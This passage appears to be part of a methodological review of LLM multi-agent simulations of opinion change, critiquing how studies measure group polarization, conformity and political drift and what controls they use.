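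An ordinary no-interaction control would be misleading here because the simulation lets an agent change its opinion only after hearing from a partner. Isolated agents would keep their starting opinions, so all the change in the interacting population would be attributed to contact. A fairer control would let isolated agents move one step each time they reread the statement. If they also moved toward agreement, the partner's argument might have done little more than give agents a chance to change. There is good evidence that these populations converge on agreement with the supplied statement, but it doesn't establish that persuasion was responsible.

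### What counts as becoming more extreme

In psychology, group polarization usually means that discussion moves a group's average further in the direction it already leaned. If $\bar{x}_0$ is the average before discussion and $\bar{x}_T$ the average afterwards, the shift is

$$G=\operatorname{sign}(\bar{x}_0)\,(\bar{x}_T-\bar{x}_0).$$

A rise in mean absolute opinion is different, as two invented groups show.

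| Opinions before | Opinions after | Mean absolute opinion | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +1, +1, +1, +2 | +1, +1, +2, +2, +2 | 1.0 → 1.6 | +0.6 |
| −1, 0, 0, +1, +1 | −2, −1, 0, +2, +2 | 0.6 → 1.4 | 0 |

Only the first group shows the classic effect, although mean absolute opinion rises more in the second.

*Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* treats a rise in mean absolute opinion as group polarization. In its experiment, small groups of agents with fixed personas posted for five rounds on a simulated forum where every agent could read every post. The researchers repeated each conversation 25 times. Mean absolute opinion generally rose more in open models run on limited hardware than in commercial models or models built for reasoning. These open models also tended to end with less evenly matched sides and more agents supporting the proposal.

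That pattern is closer to convergence on support than to a split. If the groups already leaned toward support, it would also be the classic effect, but default pull or a tendency to agree with proposals could produce it too. The experiment compares models using the same personas, so it can show that models behave differently in the same setup, but not that discussion caused the shift.

The paper measures a split as twice the smaller side's share of the agents that take a side. The final value of 0.13 for GPT-4o therefore means that the smaller side had about 6.5% of those agents, while 0.74 for Qwen2.5-72B means 37%. The measure is also ambiguous. If the researchers pooled all 25 conversations to calculate it, the Qwen result could come from groups that each agreed internally but ended on different sides.

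Its conformity rate has a similar problem, because it counts any change of stance toward the majority. The rate was 19.45% for GPT-4o and 3.13% for o1-mini. The paper suggests that the reasoning model resists social pressure better, but a model whose answers rarely change will have a low rate even if its peers have no effect on it. Asking isolated agents the same question five times would show how often their answers change without social pressure.

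In an experimental world concerning the classic discussion effect, Liu and colleagues found that a rule could increase the amount of discussion without making group opinions more extreme. Their baseline groups also talked, so the experiment tested the effect of added rules and did not compare discussion with isolation. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat more discussion as evidence of polarization.

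Fadel and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence that contact can make agents more extreme. Mean absolute opinion rose in 69 of 108 group runs but in only 3 of 36 solo runs. The scoring model tends to rate texts as more extreme than they are, but it scored both conditions, so this error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The assigned opinions were balanced, so the groups had no intended lean to strengthen, and the result is therefore not the classic group polarization effect.

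### Political drift in thousands of communities

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities and based its main description of group behavior on 9,600 of them. In a typical community, 32 agents exchanged messages for eight rounds about either a mathematics problem or a political statement. For the political statements, the personas came from profiles of real people. The experimenters decided who could talk to whom and labeled each connection friendly or unfriendly. Discussion of political statements often moved groups to the right.

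The design rules out repeated questioning as a cause of the drift better than most designs do. Agents first answered from only their persona and the question. Later prompts added only the latest messages from other agents, not the agent's own earlier answers. An isolated agent would therefore receive the same prompt every round, and nothing would make its answers drift, so the first round can serve as the no-interaction control. Partner choice can't explain the drift either, because the agents didn't choose their contacts.

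El and colleagues reduced sampling noise by having each agent vote five times and averaging the votes, with +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. Some noise remains in measures of conviction. An agent with exactly even odds would still have an average absolute score of

$$\frac{2(1)+10(0.6)+20(0.2)}{32}=0.375.$$

A community of completely undecided agents would thus appear to have some conviction. This can't explain the increase in conviction that El and colleagues report over the rounds, but the way agents write their messages might contribute to it. An agent that votes three to two writes a message for the winning side. Because its neighbors don't see how close the vote was, a weak preference can spread as if it were firm.

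The evidence that messages changed opinions is strong, but why opinions moved to the right is less clear. Longer prompts could have weakened the personas and strengthened the model's default opinion, or the agents could have become more likely to agree with any statement. If agreeing was the right-leaning answer for most statements, as it seems to be for "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", a general increase in agreement would look like a political shift. Asking about each statement and its negation would distinguish the two.

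The 3,200 communities cover only 20 political statements, each repeated across four models, ten networks and four runs. A claim that the drift holds for political questions in general therefore rests on 20 examples. The direction of the drift isn't universal either, since the GPT-3.5 populations of Piao and colleagues moved to the left.

Populations with unfriendly connections usually didn't stay divided. In El and colleagues' fitted equations, friendly agents pulled one another together more strongly than unfriendly agents pushed each other apart. This difference favors consensus, even though the prompts told agents which of their contacts were unfriendly.
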